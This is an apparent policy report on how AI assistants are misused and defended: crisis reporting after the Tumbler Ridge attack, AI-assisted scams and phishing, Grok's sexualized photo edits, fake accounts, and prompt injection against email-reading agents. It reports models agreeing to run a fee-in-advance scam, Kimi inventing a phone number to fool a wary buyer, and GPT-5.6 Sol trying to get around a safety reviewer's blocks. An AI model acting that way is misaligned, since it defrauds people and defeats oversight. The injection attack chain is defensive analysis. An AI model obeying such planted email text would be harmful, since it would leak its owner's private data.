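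The provider can also suspend the account. This makes sense when someone is using the assistant to plan violence, because it keeps the assistant from helping. But it doesn't stop the person, who can open another account or use another company's model, and it may end the only record of what they are thinking. For someone who is suicidal but threatens no one else, suspension is almost always a bad idea.

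The most serious step is to call the police. OpenAI considered it in a case that later became a national scandal in Canada.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The attacker killed two relatives at home and six people at the local secondary school, then died by suicide.

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. Its automatic systems had flagged conversations about gun violence, and human reviewers had looked at them. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed the case and that some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI decided against it. The company later said the conversations had not met its standard for a report, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the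 police after the attack, and it also found that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

The Canadian government summoned OpenAI's representatives, and the company changed its policy within weeks. It had previously looked for a target, a method and a time, but now accepted that someone could be dangerous without mentioning all three to a chatbot. It said it would consult experts in mental health and behaviour on difficult cases, set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and try harder to stop banned users from returning. It also said it would have reported the account under the new rules. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

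No one can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the household several times because of concerns about the attacker's mental health, and had once seized guns there, which were later returned to their owner. A warning from OpenAI might have changed how the police responded, or it might only have led to another visit.

The main failure in this case was the company's threshold for reporting, which was too high. Its classifier had flagged the account, and people had read the conversations. A requirement that harm be imminent is especially hard to meet when a person is still months away from acting.

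### Should the law require a report?

After Tumbler Ridge, a natural proposal was to require AI companies to report threats of violence. The best argument for this is that the provider may be the only one who knows about a threat. Companies also have reasons not to report, since reports create bad publicity and may frighten customers. A law would apply the same standard to every company and support employees who wanted to report a case.

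One precedent for intervening is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone has a duty to take reasonable steps to protect that person. Many American states have since adopted some version of the rule. An AI company may have much less to go on than a therapist, who usually knows the patient's name and has spent hours with them, because it may have only a phone number and a few messages.

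The most obvious argument against a duty is that many reports would be wrong, because violence is rare even among people who talk about it. A simple formula shows when a report is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the person would really hurt someone, B the harm that a report would prevent if so, and C the harm that it would do to a person who was never dangerous. A report does more good than harm if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

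p > C / (B + C).

If preventing an attack matters 99 times as much as sparing someone a frightening police visit, the threshold for reporting is a 1% chance of an attack, which favors reporting quite readily. But a law that punishes companies only for the cases they miss gives them a reason to report at far below 1%, and the police might then have so many warnings that they overlook the real ones. False reports can also be dangerous, because armed officers who arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis sometimes hurt that person.

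A duty could also discourage people from asking for help. Someone who tells only an AI about their violent thoughts may do so because it won't tell anyone. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they required therapists to warn potential victims. He estimated that the requirement increased homicides by 5%, possibly because patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided difficult patients. A single study of therapists can't settle the question for chatbots, but it is a reason to take the worry seriously. Users could also move to Incognito Chat or run a model on their own computer, where a report is impossible.

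Then the police have to find the person. An app usually reveals an IP address, which gives a rough location. With a phone call or a text, the provider may have only the number, and someone with an Ohio area code may now live in Texas. The phone carrier can often locate a mobile in an emergency, but the police have to ask it to. If they find the right person only half the time, B falls by half and the threshold in the example rises from 1% to about 2%.

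The phone number may also point to the wrong person. An attacker who has taken over someone's number through a SIM swap could text threats to an assistant to get armed police sent to the victim's door. Hoaxers already do this with false emergency calls, a practice known as swatting. A company that had to report threats within minutes would have little time to notice the trick.

A narrow duty to report seems better than a broad one. It could require a report when a trained reviewer concludes that someone is seriously threatening others, even if that person hasn't named a date. The law could also protect companies from liability for careful decisions to report or not to report. For people at risk of suicide, it makes more sense to begin with a crisis line and a trusted contact, and to call emergency services only when they seem to be in immediate danger.

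### California's crisis rules

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires much less than this. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. A company may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, like a suicide hotline or crisis text line. The company also has to publish details of the protocol on its website.

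From 1 July 2027, companies will have to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, without including any user's personal information. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

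SB 243 doesn't require the company to have a human review the conversation or to tell a relative or the police. It's also unclear whether the law covers personal agents. It excludes bots used only for customer service or for certain business and productivity purposes, so a dot that just moved appointments might fall outside it, but one that also talked to its owner every night about her divorce probably wouldn't.

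Incognito Chat could meet the referral requirement, because the model can give out a hotline number without anyone at Meta seeing the conversation. If the law applies to Incognito Chat, the annual reporting requirement would be harder to meet, because Meta would have to count the referrals and has designed the system so that it can't see what its classifiers detect.

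## Fraud, spam and harassment carried out with the system

People also use AI assistants to defraud and harass others, most of whom never signed up for the assistant. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion in losses to online crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026). That total covers many kinds of crime, and it is unclear how much involved AI.

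### The economics of a scam

A scammer has to find targets, make contact, build trust, ask for money and collect it. Whether this is worth doing depends on

profit per target = success rate × payment − cost of contact.

Suppose a scammer offers free garden furniture and asks for a $35 delivery fee. If a worker on $3 an hour spends 20 minutes chatting with each target, each conversation costs $1, so the scam loses money unless at least one target in 35 pays. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had AI models act out a scam like this for about 1.5 cents per conversation. At that price, the scam breaks even if about one target in 2,300 pays.

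Scammers who write their own messages drop people who seem poor or sceptical, because those people aren't worth weeks of chat. A scammer with a cheap model can keep trying nearly everyone.

But AI doesn't cut every cost equally.

| Step | What AI makes cheaper | What still costs money |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Reading public posts for personal details | Lists of numbers and addresses |
| First contact | Writing and translating messages | Accounts, phone numbers and adverts |
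| Building trust | Chatting with many people for weeks | Fake identities |
| Asking for money | Requests for small sums | Skilled staff, for large sums |
| Collecting it | Very little | Bank accounts in other people's names |

Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, collected posts from 200 public Instagram accounts and found that 10 to 15 posts per person were enough for a model to personalize a scam email. The emails typically included only one or two true details, and the other details were invented. People who read them still found them less suspicious than real scam emails.

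AI helps scammers least with collecting the money. They often use mule accounts, which are bank accounts held by other people, and gradually lose these accounts as banks detect them. Banks find the payments hard to spot because the victims approve them.

### Phishing emails sent to older volunteers

Phishing emails try to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password. Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California (*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, 2025).

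The researchers used nine emails written by five chatbots. They sent each volunteer between one and three of them, 268 emails in total, and gave each email its own link to track who clicked. The links led straight to a page explaining the study. Twelve volunteers, or 11%, clicked. Because the group was so small, the true rate among similar people could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual, but clicking a link also doesn't mean someone would have lost money. The test had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI is better at phishing than people. Meta AI's emails drew eight of the 12 clicks, but Reuters cautioned that the test didn't measure which chatbot deceives best, according to Carrier Management (2025).

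An earlier experiment did compare automated emails with other phishing emails. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that researched each target online, then wrote and sent a personalized email without human help. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that 54% of recipients clicked, about the same as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. Matching the experts is more than enough for a scammer, because experts are expensive. The two experiments used different emails and different people, so the gap between 54% and 11% doesn't tell us much.

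### Romance scams

Romance scams depend on trust. The scammer poses as a friend or partner for weeks, then steers the victim into a fake investment. Many of these operations run from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked people do much of the work.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 scam insiders and five victims. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and chatting with them, largely from scripts. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 said they used ChatGPT daily, for tasks such as translation and drafting replies. None described a model running a whole scam. They said that trafficked labour still cost less than a model, and that managers left the final request for money to their most skilled people.

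The researchers then tested whether a model could gain people's trust. Twenty-two people completed a week of WhatsApp chats with two partners, whom they believed were both human, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with added delays and typing mistakes. The other was a university employee who had trained for six hours using real scammers' methods. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participants to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform.

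The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also gave the AI higher trust scores, a difference so large that it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007).

This result is limited evidence that AI would outperform real scammers. The employees had no experience of fraud, while a real scammer has months of practice and may face violence for missing a quota. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some people may have preferred the AI's app itself. And few people would take installing a free app as seriously as handing over their savings. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a model from early 2025 could do the longest and most labour-intensive part of the scam.

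Content filters failed to detect romance scams when Gressel and colleagues tested three of them on 250 invented conversations. Every flag was a mistake, such as treating an affectionate joke as harassment. One of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught 98% of fake tax scams, which contain obvious threats. A romance scam reads like a friendship until somebody asks for money, and a human scammer may do that in a separate conversation.

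### Models that agree to run a scam

Squire, of the security company F-Secure, tested whether ten recent models would run the free-furniture scam if simply asked. The instructions told each model to get a delivery fee in advance and never used the word "scam". The same model also played the buyer, in four versions from trusting to wary. The buyer paid in 61% of the 1,200 conversations. The table covers six of the models, with 120 conversations each. The few remaining conversations ended without a deal.

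| Model playing the seller | Buyer paid in advance | Seller accepted payment on delivery | Seller refused or warned the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 4 | 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 29 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 41 | 0 |
| Muse Spark Open | 58 | 1 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 88 | 7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

By refusals alone, GPT and the two Claude models would look about equally unsafe, but Opus protected most buyers by agreeing to payment on delivery. In 133 conversations, the seller acknowledged a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and the buyer still paid. One Sonnet seller reasoned that it did intend to deliver the furniture.

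Only the wariest buyer was hard to fool, because it required proof that it was dealing with a real person it could find again. Kimi got around this requirement by inventing a phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid each time.

The 61% figure can't predict how people would behave, because the buyers were models instructed to want the furniture. Squire also left out the parts of the scam that AI doesn't make much easier, such as keeping a marketplace account open and moving the money. The sellers' willingness is more worrying. If one company's model refuses, a scammer can use another's or run an open model privately. Refusals may still have some effect, because the insiders in the study by Gressel and colleagues had orders to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

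### What the providers have caught

Real operations mostly combine people and models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men with social media adverts for a fake dating agency. The adverts led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to Telegram, where human scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing them for larger and larger payments. The scammers' messages suggested that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI thought the targeted adverts were a key reason the scam reached people, so AI-generated text alone probably wouldn't have been enough.

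Another Cambodian network combined romance and investment scams with fake police fines. OpenAI found it after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a network of fake dating apps, and cautions that its cases are the most notable rather than typical misuse. These reports show that such scams exist but not how common they are, because a provider can describe only what it catches.

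OpenAI says that ChatGPT flags more scams than it helps commit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This is plausible, since people worried about a message they received far outnumber scammers. But one scammer's conversation can produce messages for hundreds of people, so comparing the number of conversations doesn't show whether ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it helps commit.

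### Grok's altered photos

The abuse of Grok around New Year 2026 took place in public. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav. Someone could reply to a woman's photo, tag Grok and ask it to put her in a bikini. Grok then posted the altered picture in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it. Other users could also see the short request and copy it.

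The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images over 11 days, including images of men and children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of a sample of 20,000 images as sexualized, and that the Center applied that share to all 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made.

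The group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, as The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group didn't examine the prompts or original photos, so it couldn't tell how many of the people had consented. It also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualized children. That corresponds to roughly 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the real number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

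X first warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. On 9 January it limited image editing to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on edits that undress people. X took these steps in the wrong order. Requiring payment reduces requests and makes the people behind them easier to trace, but paying users can still undress strangers. X could have switched off edits of real people on the first day and worked out the details later. Reuters found that Grok went on making sexualized images even when users said the subjects hadn't consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

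Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January and can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In October Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied with the law. A European Union ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the start of December 2026. The European Commission's investigation was still open, and X's official risk reports had never assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

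Grok's replies were public, so outsiders could sample and count them. If a personal agent made such pictures in a private thread, only the provider could do that, and the woman in the photo might never find out.

Harassment can also be much smaller in scale. The harasser usually isn't after money and may target only one person, such as a former partner. An assistant can write the victim a hundred different messages as easily as one, so a filter that looks for repeated text won't catch them. Live Science's *AI chatbots are turbocharging violence against women and girls*, an opinion article by a researcher, says that chatbots have also given personalized advice on stalking.

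### Fake accounts

People can get around a provider's per-account limits by opening more accounts. The best figures are on companies that secretly used Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called illicit distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 at once and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

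The people behind such accounts use disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections that hide where they are. Anthropic (2026) says it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts run for the Chinese company Alibaba, and that the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Spammers and scammers can use the same methods.

Another Chinese company, Moonshot, sent Claude almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests in ten days, using 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, so any daily limit low enough to stop it would have been too low for ordinary customers.

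### Artificial text and call charges

Fraudsters can also make money from phone charges. In SMS pumping, a fraudster makes a deal with a small carrier that controls a block of phone numbers. A program repeatedly enters those numbers on a company's sign-up page, and the company pays to text a login code to each one. The carrier earns a fee for every text it receives and shares that fee with the fraudster. At 10 cents a text, 200,000 codes would cost the company $20,000. Elon Musk said in 2022 that this kind of fraud was costing Twitter, now X, about $60 million a year.

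The owner of a toll-free line pays for incoming calls, and part of the money can go to the carrier where each call began. A dishonest carrier can therefore generate thousands of automatic calls and collect money for every minute. Human clerks soon hang up on a recording, but an AI answering the phone may talk to it for as long as the call stays connected.

OpenAI's limit of 30 free minutes a month reduces the loss from any one number, but a caller can avoid the limit by faking a different number each time. Calls from 10,000 fake numbers could last 300,000 minutes, which would cost $6,000 at 2 cents a minute. The provider can also end calls that don't sound like real conversations and cap daily spending for each carrier. Agents that make calls need a rule against calling expensive numbers, or a fraudster could tell one to ring a premium-rate line that he owns.

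### Why limits per account fail

Suppose a provider lets each account contact 50 new people a day. Someone with 20,000 accounts can still reach a million. Limits work much better when accounts are expensive, because the price becomes part of the cost of contact:

cost of contact = cost of the AI conversation + price of an account ÷ people contacted before the provider bans it.

If 1% of targets pay $35, the scammer earns an average of 35 cents per target, before the cent or two spent on AI. Ignoring that expense, the scammer recovers the price of a $1 account after three contacts. The scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied often bought identities for their fake profiles at $70 to $100 each. An account that cost $85 would need 243 contacts to break even. If a provider banned every scam account after 100 contacts, the scammer would lose an average of $50 on each $85 account but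 still make $34 on each $1 account.

Making new accounts wait a week before they can contact strangers makes fraud a little harder and gives the provider time to notice when many accounts share a payment card or act at the same moments. However, patient fraudsters open accounts well in advance, and the wait also prevents an honest customer from having the system call her dentist to move an appointment on the first day.

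Limiting how many conversations a provider's agents can start with each recipient works against harassers even when accounts are cheap. If the limit is two a week for any private person, a harasser with 1,000 accounts can still start only two conversations a week with the victim. Businesses need a higher limit, since a dentist's office may hear from dozens of patients' agents. The limit also does little against a scammer who writes once to each of a million people. OpenAI's stricter rule, that a dot can text only its owner, prevents scammers from using dots to text anyone else.

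All these limits depend on the provider's own system sending the messages. When scammers copy text from ChatGPT into WhatsApp, only WhatsApp can count the recipients. Companies therefore need to share what they know, as WhatsApp did with OpenAI. Anthropic also shares technical details of fraudulent accounts with other AI companies, and tries to link accounts run by the same organization so it can ban them together.

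A shared blocklist also spreads mistakes to every company that uses it. Carriers recycle phone numbers, so someone who gets a scammer's old number could be locked out of several services without knowing why. Entries should expire, and companies should offer a way to appeal that doesn't depend on the blocked number.

### Whom stricter checks exclude

Payment and identity checks raise the price of an account the most, but they also exclude honest people. In 2023 the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, found that about 5.6 million US households had no bank account. Other people have no current ID, or have good reasons not to share it, such as a woman hiding from a violent partner who may not want another company to hold her name and address. Criminal gangs, meanwhile, can buy stolen identities and absorb the cost.

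Anthropic can require an identity check when its systems detect signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that fail. Most customers therefore avoid the check, but an honest user whom the system flags by mistake may have no ID to show.

Tying the check to what the assistant can do makes more sense. An open phone line that only answers questions doesn't need one, but it is reasonable to ask people for a payment card or an ID before they can use an agent to email or phone thousands of strangers. People who have neither could still get answers, but they couldn't have the assistant contact others for them.

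## Attacks on the assistant through incoming messages

A fraudster who can get somebody else's assistant to work for him doesn't need his own account. Anyone who knows the Ohio woman's email address can send her a message, and if her dot reads her inbox, that message goes into the model along with her own requests. An agent with its own address, such as a Grok Bot, is just as exposed.

Prompt injection is text in an email, message or page that an AI wrongly treats as an instruction. OpenAI compares it to phishing, except that the sender is trying to fool an AI instead of a person. It can work because a language model receives the system prompt, the owner's request and a stranger's email as one text. The model is trained to follow instructions in some parts of that text and only read the others, but this training sometimes fails. In December 2025, both OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security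 Centre said the problem may never disappear completely, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*.

### From an email to an unwanted action

Suppose the woman asks her dot to read her new mail every morning and list what needs an answer. One email looks like a newsletter from a garden centre. Near the bottom is a line addressed to AI assistants, asking them to reply with their owner's appointments for the week. A current model would almost certainly ignore anything so crude, but a model that fell for it would go through these steps:

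1. It opens the newsletter, because the owner asked about all her mail.
2. It takes the line about appointments as part of its task.
3. It looks in her calendar, which she connected weeks ago.
4. It replies to the newsletter with her appointments, then gives her the summary she asked for. She may notice nothing.

The theft needs hostile text, private data (here, the calendar) and a way to send the data out (here, the ability to reply). The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", according to SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that security specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training organization, advise companies not to give any one agent all three.

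That advice is hard to apply to a personal agent, because people want one that reads their mail, keeps track of their plans and replies on their behalf. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a survey in which 36% of consumers had given an agent access to their email, 27% to their calendar and 20% to financial accounts.

An attacker can also do harm without stealing data. According to The Decoder, an automated attacker that OpenAI built for security tests found an email that could make an agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. A broader guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, covers such cases because it counts any ability to change things outside the agent as a risk, not just the ability to send data.

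### EchoLeak and later repairs

The best-known early case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security showed that one email could make Copilot leak internal files without the recipient clicking on anything. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, before Aim published its findings, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

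Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, blamed a design in which agents handle trusted and untrusted text in the same "thought process" (Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Most agents still work this way, so many repairs since then have closed one route at a time. For example, OpenAI blocked a way of leaking Gmail data through ChatGPT. A researcher then found a way around the block, which OpenAI fixed in December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. In October 2026, TechRadar reported a flaw in the agent Manus, since fixed, which let an email run hidden code. Manus warned the owner only after the code had run.

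Models have also become much harder to fool. In a 2025 test, ChatGPT followed hostile instructions in an email half the time, according to @IT's *ChatGPTを「AIへのプロンプトインジェクションは防げない」前提で守る方法 OpenAIが解説* (2026). By August 2026, simulated attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI measured 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots. The 2025 result isn't directly comparable because that test used different attacks, but the improvement from Sol to Astra is large.

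It is unclear how often criminals try this. Google found 32% more malicious attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025, but SC Media noted in August that the most prominent examples were still researchers' demonstrations.

### OpenAI's tests of dots

Before launching dots, OpenAI tested whether hostile emails could make them disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. It wrote the emails with a version of GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. GPT-Red had details of the dot's task, its tools and the rules for when it must ask its owner for confirmation, which is more information than most real attackers would have.

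In the larger test, OpenAI ran 100 simulations in which each dot received 500 emails: 334 harmless ones and 166 attacks with realistic senders. OpenAI scored none of the 16,600 attacks as successful. In the records its staff inspected, dots commonly flagged the suspicious requests, held back from risky actions and informed or consulted the user.

In the other test, GPT-Red wrote an email, saw how the dot responded and which tools it used, and then revised the email. Each new version went to a dot that had not received the earlier ones. GPT-Red did this in 100 separate chains, and none of its 2,638 valid attempts succeeded.

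OpenAI's testers and outside specialists also attacked dots, impersonating coworkers, shopping sites and other AI agents in simulated workplaces with invented data. Dots resisted attacks through attachments and hidden instructions, and generally did not send data to outside addresses. Several testers tried to collect sensitive data or add outsiders to internal meetings, but every attempt failed.

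The testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules, which fixed the problems in the selected scenarios it retested, including some in which the owner had told the dot never to ask permission. OpenAI then launched dots while still working on some known vulnerabilities. It argued that the remaining attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, together with either a very permissive owner or advanced techniques across several services, and were often hard to reproduce. That is a reasonable basis for a launch, but OpenAI didn't report how many attacks the testers tried or how many worked, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

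### What zero successes can prove

If the 16,600 attacks were independent, the rule of three (3/n) would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.018%, or about 180 successes per million attacks. The true rate could be far lower. But emails cost little to send, so a criminal who reached a million dots might still profit from 180 diverted payments.

The attacks weren't really independent, though. The 166 in one run went to the same dot, with the same task and the same growing history, so they may have tended to fail together. It is safest to count each run as one test. With no successes in 100 runs, the limit is 3/100, so at least one email could succeed against up to about 3% of dots attacked this way.

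How this translates into a rate per email depends on the correlation between attacks in the same run, ρ. The 16,600 attacks carry roughly as much information as

16,600 / (1 + 165ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation within a run | Equivalent independent attacks | Upper limit per million attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,600 | 180 |
| 0.01 | about 6,300 | 480 |
| 0.1 | about 950 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 100 | 30,000 |

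The bottom row describes an extreme case in which a dot falls for every attack in a run or for none. We can't tell from OpenAI's results which row is right, because correlation between successes can't be measured when there were no successes. The 2,638 refined attempts would give a limit of 0.11% if they were independent, but successive versions of one email are closely related, so the 3% limit from the 100 chains is a better guide.

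The larger test was also unrealistic in that a third of the mail was hostile. A dot that has already seen 50 attacks may be more suspicious of the next email than one that has seen only newsletters and school notices.

A public experiment provides some evidence for this. A developer gave an OpenClaw agent its own inbox and a secret file, then invited people to get the secret out by email. According to Willison (2026), nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. But *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* reports that the agent began skipping emails after a few hundred attacks, and that around email 500 it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated exercise. OpenAI's test with fresh dots avoids this problem, so its result may better reflect how an agent handles a single, well-written attack on an ordinary day.

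The experiment also showed that attackers can cause trouble without getting any data. Google suspended the agent's account for three days because it received so much mail, and the developer paid hundreds of dollars for the model to read it all.

### Attackers who adapt

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the attacker GPT-Red got past GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a replicated attack contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. Its attacks also work outside simulations. After practising on a copy of the AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

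But OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra. The tests therefore measured how well dots resist a kind of attacker that their model was trained against. People who write differently, or who think of a trick GPT-Red never tried, could succeed more often.

The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks from its attack contests on Astra. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, that would be about 0.6% per attempt. The test covered coding, computer use and other tools, and didn't use dots with their special confirmation rules. It therefore doesn't contradict the clean results of the email tests, but it does suggest that those tests shouldn't be the only evidence.

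Attackers can also change their methods after an assistant launches. According to SC Media, researchers tested 12 published defences against people who were free to adapt their attacks, and those people got past all 12. Developers can test their own defences with the adaptive attacks in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which were collected in a public contest against an email assistant.

An average success rate can badly understate this danger. Suppose only one attack email in 10,000 works on a dot. An attacker who tries 10,000 different ones on his own dot has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and he can then send only that one to everybody else. Because all dots use the same model and much the same rules, it may work on a large fraction of them.

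A provider can try to find such attacks before attackers do by paying outsiders to report them. Meta has paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings about Muse, out of more than 630 reports, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. One $90,000 reward was for a web page that got Muse to do things its safeguards should have blocked. Another was for text that got past the filter meant to hide login codes in email, so the protection Meta promised at launch was incomplete.

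Meta says it has fixed both problems and that its classifiers now detect the web page attack and 100 variations of it. Even if the variations were independent, classifiers that caught all 100 could still miss up to about 3% of such attacks. Meta didn't say how often the classifiers flag harmless pages.

### Training and separation

OpenAI trains its models to resist prompt injection by having GPT-Red attack them in simulations. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defending model earns one when it resists and still finishes its original task. As the defending models improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

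This takes about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this type. A model could also become too suspicious to be useful. For example, a dentist's email asking a patient to confirm her date of birth contains an instruction, but her dot should probably tell her about it. OpenAI reports that its training didn't reduce models' normal abilities or make them refuse legitimate requests more often.

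A more fundamental defence is to separate instructions from data. The simplest version labels outside text and tells the model never to obey instructions inside it. This helps, but it still depends on the model following the rule.

Stronger designs use two models. One sees only the owner's request, makes a plan and can use tools. The other reads the outside text and can only fill in blanks in the plan. If the owner asks to accept the first Friday appointment her dentist offers, the first model fixes the plan before the second reads the dentist's email. A hostile email could supply a wrong time, but it couldn't add a step that forwards her bank statements. In Google DeepMind's version, called CaMeL, ordinary software also applies fixed rules to allow or block each proposed action.

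These designs make an agent less flexible. "Deal with whatever the school has sent me" is a normal request, but an agent can't plan for it without reading the school's email. Reddy and Gujral similarly warn that keeping outside email away from trusted content can make an assistant ignore relevant information. This may be why no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the two-model design by August 2026, according to SC Media.

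### Limits on what the agent can do

Providers can also plan for some attacks to succeed by limiting the damage they can do. @IT explains that OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker. A caller will eventually fool one of the staff, so a sensible company caps the refunds staff can give. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard that looks for attempts to send information from a conversation to a third party. When it finds one, it asks the user to confirm or has the agent find another way to proceed.

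Dots have a stricter limit when they look for useful information without being asked. They can read connected sources and save private notes, but their research tools can't message other people, change content through connected apps or control a browser. The owner can't switch this limit off, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. An attacker therefore can't use the dot to send out stolen data while nobody is watching. But a hostile instruction might conceivably survive in the notes and affect the dot later, when it has more tools, so OpenAI's other checks still matter.

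ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode limits outgoing connections more generally. It also turns off live connections to other services, file downloads and agent mode, so it would remove most of what people want from a personal agent. Such limits can have bugs too. InfoCom's *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode, and that OpenAI had fixed the flaw in September 2026.

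### Review by another model

A second model can check what the agent is about to do. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a reviewer in Gemini that compares the user's original request, the steps so far and the exact details of the proposed action. If the action would have serious effects, the reviewer stops it until the user confirms, even if the user has already chosen "always allow" for that website or tool.

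Dots have a similar reviewer, called auto-review. It blocks actions it classifies as unsafe and tells the dot not to try anything similar. This only works if the agent complies. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a block 5% of the time, while Astra never did.

OpenAI tested the reviewer on records from its employees' dots. It had Astra edit the records so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the user's permission. There were 30 cases in each of six categories, including data disclosure, spending and unauthorized messages. The reviewer generally did well, but it was somewhat weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorized the action. OpenAI made the cases difficult on purpose. With only 30 cases per category, a reviewer that caught 27 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

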